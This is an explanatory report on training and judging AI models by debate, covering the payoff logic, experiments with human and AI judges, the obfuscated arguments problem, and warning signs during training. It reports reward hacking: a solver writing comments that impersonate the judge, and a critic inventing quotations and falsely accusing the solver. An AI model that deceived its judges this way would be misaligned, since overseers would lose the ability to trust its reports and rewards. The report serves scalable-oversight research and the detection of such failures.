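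The two uses differ most when search is unavailable. Documents in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so without them the model in the worked example is again wrong on 60% of questions, and Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on HalluHard rises from 30.2% to 60.0%. A developer who relies on search should also run every test without it, since users may not notice an outage if the answers are just as fluent. The model trained with retrieved evidence keeps its improvement, because it answered all the test questions from memory. But it learned only to leave out doubtful claims, so it still needs a document to supply a fact it never learned.

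## Training and judging by debate

Some questions have no answer key and no document that settles them. If a model is asked whether a long proof is sound, for example, there may be nobody able to grade its answer. For such cases, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two models argue before a judge who knows less than they do, with the judge's verdict deciding the reward. Like ratings by unaided people, this rewards whatever the judge approves of, but each model also gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

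### The rules and the payoffs

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both models see the question and each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training makes each model more likely to do whatever wins. One side's gain is the other's loss.

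Once training is over, the model can simply answer the question, with no opponent and no judge.

Irving and colleagues assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and debate depends on this assumption. Suppose a judge sides with an honest debater over a lying one 70% of the time, and picks at random when both are honest or both lie. The table shows a debater's chance of winning with this judge and with a worse one.

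| Judge sides with honesty | Debater's choice | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Honest | 50% | 70% |
| | Lying | 30% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | Honest | 50% | 40% |
| | Lying | 60% | 50% |

Debate rewards honesty only when the judge picks an honest debater over a lying one more than 50% of the time. At 70%, honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, whatever the opponent does. At 40%, lying raises it by 10 points, so the same reward teaches the model to lie.

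Debate can reward false answers even if the judge sides with the honest debater more than half the time on average. Suppose the judge sides with the honest debater 75% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 25% of the time on the tenth, where the judge believes a popular misconception. The average is 70%, but a model that can predict what the judge believes will win more often if it repeats the misconceptions, much as the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* would.

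Irving and colleagues give an example in which lying fails. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for her count in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one is too high, and Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again. After about six splits they are down to a single number, such as 91, that Alice has to call prime. The judge only needs to check the additions and see that 91 is 7 × 13. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have had no false one to pick. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 splits.

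The researchers also prove that, with perfect play, debate before a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A judge who checks one model's answer without an opponent can settle only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof assumes that debaters always find the best move and that the judge makes no mistakes on simple steps, and the researchers present the result as an analogy.

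"AI Safety via Debate" tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge was a classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without a debate. But the setup prevented debaters from lying about a pixel, and most debates in words have no such safeguard.

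### Debates that help a judge decide

Most later experiments tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge, and did not train the debaters on the verdicts. They are still relevant to training because, when one debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy is the chance of siding with the honest debater, as used in the table above. That accuracy may change once the debaters have learned from training which arguments win.

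In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool showed the judge which quotations came from it. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half.

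| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These gains arose partly because the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, and the debate passed some of it on. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and TruthfulQA, with AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, though giving the judge the article worked better. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

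An adviser who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is also a weak baseline for debate. When the 2024 study let the adviser choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. Training on those verdicts would reward the adviser's errors. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often.

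#### People with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people on COVID-19, a subject on which many had already made up their minds. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims as true or false before and after three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. The debaters and advisers had relevant sources to cite.

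| Judges | Debate: before → after | Single adviser: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The 15.2-point improvement in the paper's summary for people with mainstream views is the gap between their final scores under the two methods, and half of it comes from the adviser making their answers less accurate. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics could be due to chance.

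A single adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started out right. Only 49.3% of them kept their correct answer. Judges were also badly overconfident after talking to an adviser. The average squared error of their stated confidence was 0.335, whereas always stating 50% would have given 0.25. After a debate the error was lower, at 0.231, but their confidence still carried little information.

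The most recent human experiment, from October 2026, used harder conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, with up to 100 words per turn. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the margin of error.

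The debate corrected many false beliefs, but random guessing would score 50% on these pairs. Based on the payoff table, an honest debater facing a liar before these judges would win 57.6% of the time, so honesty would give only a slight advantage.

AI judges gave mixed results. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Both already answered most questions correctly, which left less room for improvement than in the human experiment. Weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on their starting accuracy.

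#### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers a possible explanation for the uneven results. The study tested whether debate would help a weak judge assign more accurate rewards. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. In the comparison condition, a model defended its own solution without a critic.

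The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones. They also read samples of the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from critic | Judge did its own checking: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
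| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | none (1.4 points) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | none (−0.2 points) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that gained were also the most capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, later added a test on mathematics and described the condition for a gain as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

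Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because an accepted error earns a reward. Further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing, so a developer who only needs a verdict can save money by stopping after one critique. Because the critic was free to agree, this setup is closer to an independent review than to the original game.

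### Training on the verdict

Better verdicts don't guarantee a better model, because training also rewards arguments that fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early test, trained models to debate questions about stories and found that judges became more accurate. The debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment did not show whether the model's own answers would improve.

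Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the ratings. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems by itself and did not change during training. The model wrote a solution and then, given a different prompt, a critique of it. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If the judge accepted it in six votes, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

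The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one run that shows how well training can work when true answers are available.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the answer key, but that is only 2 percentage points. Its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to write comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy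 peaks, so a method that keeps its gains is more useful than one that requires stopping training at the right moment.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. The researchers also warn that their statistics overstate how certain the 2-point gain is, because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent.

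#### What the critic learned

The critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even a correct one. By the end of training, the solver was right on about three quarters of the problems, and on those the critic could gain only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid this by letting both debaters give the same answer. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward had more influence than the prompt. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem.

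In early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left no room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless the developer restricts them.

When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored its accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. So rebuttals, which added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' one-off verdicts, can help during training if the judge is weak.

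Another experiment suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the truth. Evidently, a critic can detect a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge that it is wrong.

### Arguments too tangled to check

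In the prime-number debate, Bob can always find the false half, but the flaw in a real argument may be harder to find. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't point to the flaw. If it challenges a step at random, 99 times in 100 the judge will find that the step is fine. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It breaks the assumption behind debate, because the lie is easy to produce and almost impossible to refute.

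As Elasky and colleagues recount, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed prover–estimator debate to reduce this risk. The prover model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator model gives each a probability instead of having to find the faulty one. In the example, the estimator could give every step 99%. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 37% chance of being right, and the liar would fail to establish its conclusion. An honest argument of the same length needs probabilities much closer to 100% to succeed, so the guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

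In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou implemented this protocol with language models and reinforcement learning, using questions about long texts that had checkable answers. They report that the incentives were misaligned even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

Another response is to ignore how convincing an argument is and count only checks with a known chance of exposing a falsehood. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is reliable. For example, one random test for the product of two large matrices exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five independent tests miss an error at most about 3% of the time, however persuasive the model is. But if a person carries out each test correctly only 95% of the time, a true claim has only about a 77% chance of passing all five. For most questions about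 history or medicine, nobody has a test with a known chance of catching an error.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models cooperate instead of compete. The models look for the source of their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions where the models had disagreed, judges were right 62.1% of the time after this process, compared with 49.2% after a debate. The method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. It is therefore useful for helping judges, but it doesn't replace debate as a training reward, because rewarding models for agreeing would teach them to agree whether or not they were right.

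### Persuasion and belief

Judges may also side with whoever argues better, a worry that has grown as models have become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did.

Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. The result supports the central assumption of debate, but these judges could rely on verified quotations. When the judge is weak and no tool checks quotations, debaters can invent them, as happened in the 2026 mathematics experiment.

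Whether a debater believes what it is arguing might also matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, keeping only questions on which the models were consistent. The models then debated both sides. They won more often when defending their own view, which fits the idea that lying is harder. Yet when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those written against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards polish could therefore favor arguments that the debater doesn't believe.

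When the models could choose a side, they also tended to defend the one likely to appeal to the judge described to them, even when it conflicted with their own view. The questions had no right answers, so the study concerns only honesty. A model that believes a popular misconception would have the same advantage in arguing for it, and an opponent that is a copy of the same model may be unable to correct it.

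### Signs of failure

In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the clearest sign of trouble was that reward rose while accuracy fell. A developer who wants to use debate on questions without known answers therefore needs a separate set of similar questions with known answers that is never used for rewards. For each saved version of the model, the developer should use this set to measure how often the model's answers are right, how often the judge accepts right answers, and how often the judge accepts wrong ones.

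The judge's overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose the model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly.

| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Late | 75 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 80% | 0.95 |

The judge is equally accurate at both stages, but it accepts four times as many false answers at the later one because the solver has learned to mislead it. If the judge instead starts to reject more correct answers, the critic is probably misleading it.

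Other signs are visible in the transcripts. Critiques get longer or more emphatic, quotations don't match their source, and the judge stops doing its own checking. In the mathematics runs without a critic, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Speaking order can also distort the results. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that whoever spoke second had a significant advantage, so debaters should swap places or write at the same time.

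Before any training, the developer can test whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does alone. The judge should also be more accurate with a debate than without one, including on questions where it starts with a false belief. A comparison with a single adviser assigned to a random side is much weaker evidence that debate helps.

### What a winning debater says

A debater scores best by giving the answer that the judge is least likely to reject after hearing the case against it. That answer is true if the judge can recognise the better argument, and false if the judge still holds a mistaken belief after the debate. Debate also can't supply a fact that neither model has seen, such as a person's birthday. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but a judge who prefers a definite answer would reward an invented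 date instead.

Nobody yet knows how well the gains carry over. The 2026 training experiment tested new problems, but all of them were mathematics. The model's reward on these problems stayed closer to its training reward when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from the answer key. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, learning to fool the judge may transfer more easily than learning to answer correctly. People's improved judgment may not carry far either. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related claim after a debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

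A model trained by debate keeps what it has learned when it answers alone, so users don't have to run a second model and read an argument for every question, as they do when they use debate to help them decide. Further training could undo these gains, though. If a later stage rewards the model for convincing the same judge with no critic present, that stage recreates the conditions under which Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to impersonate the judge.
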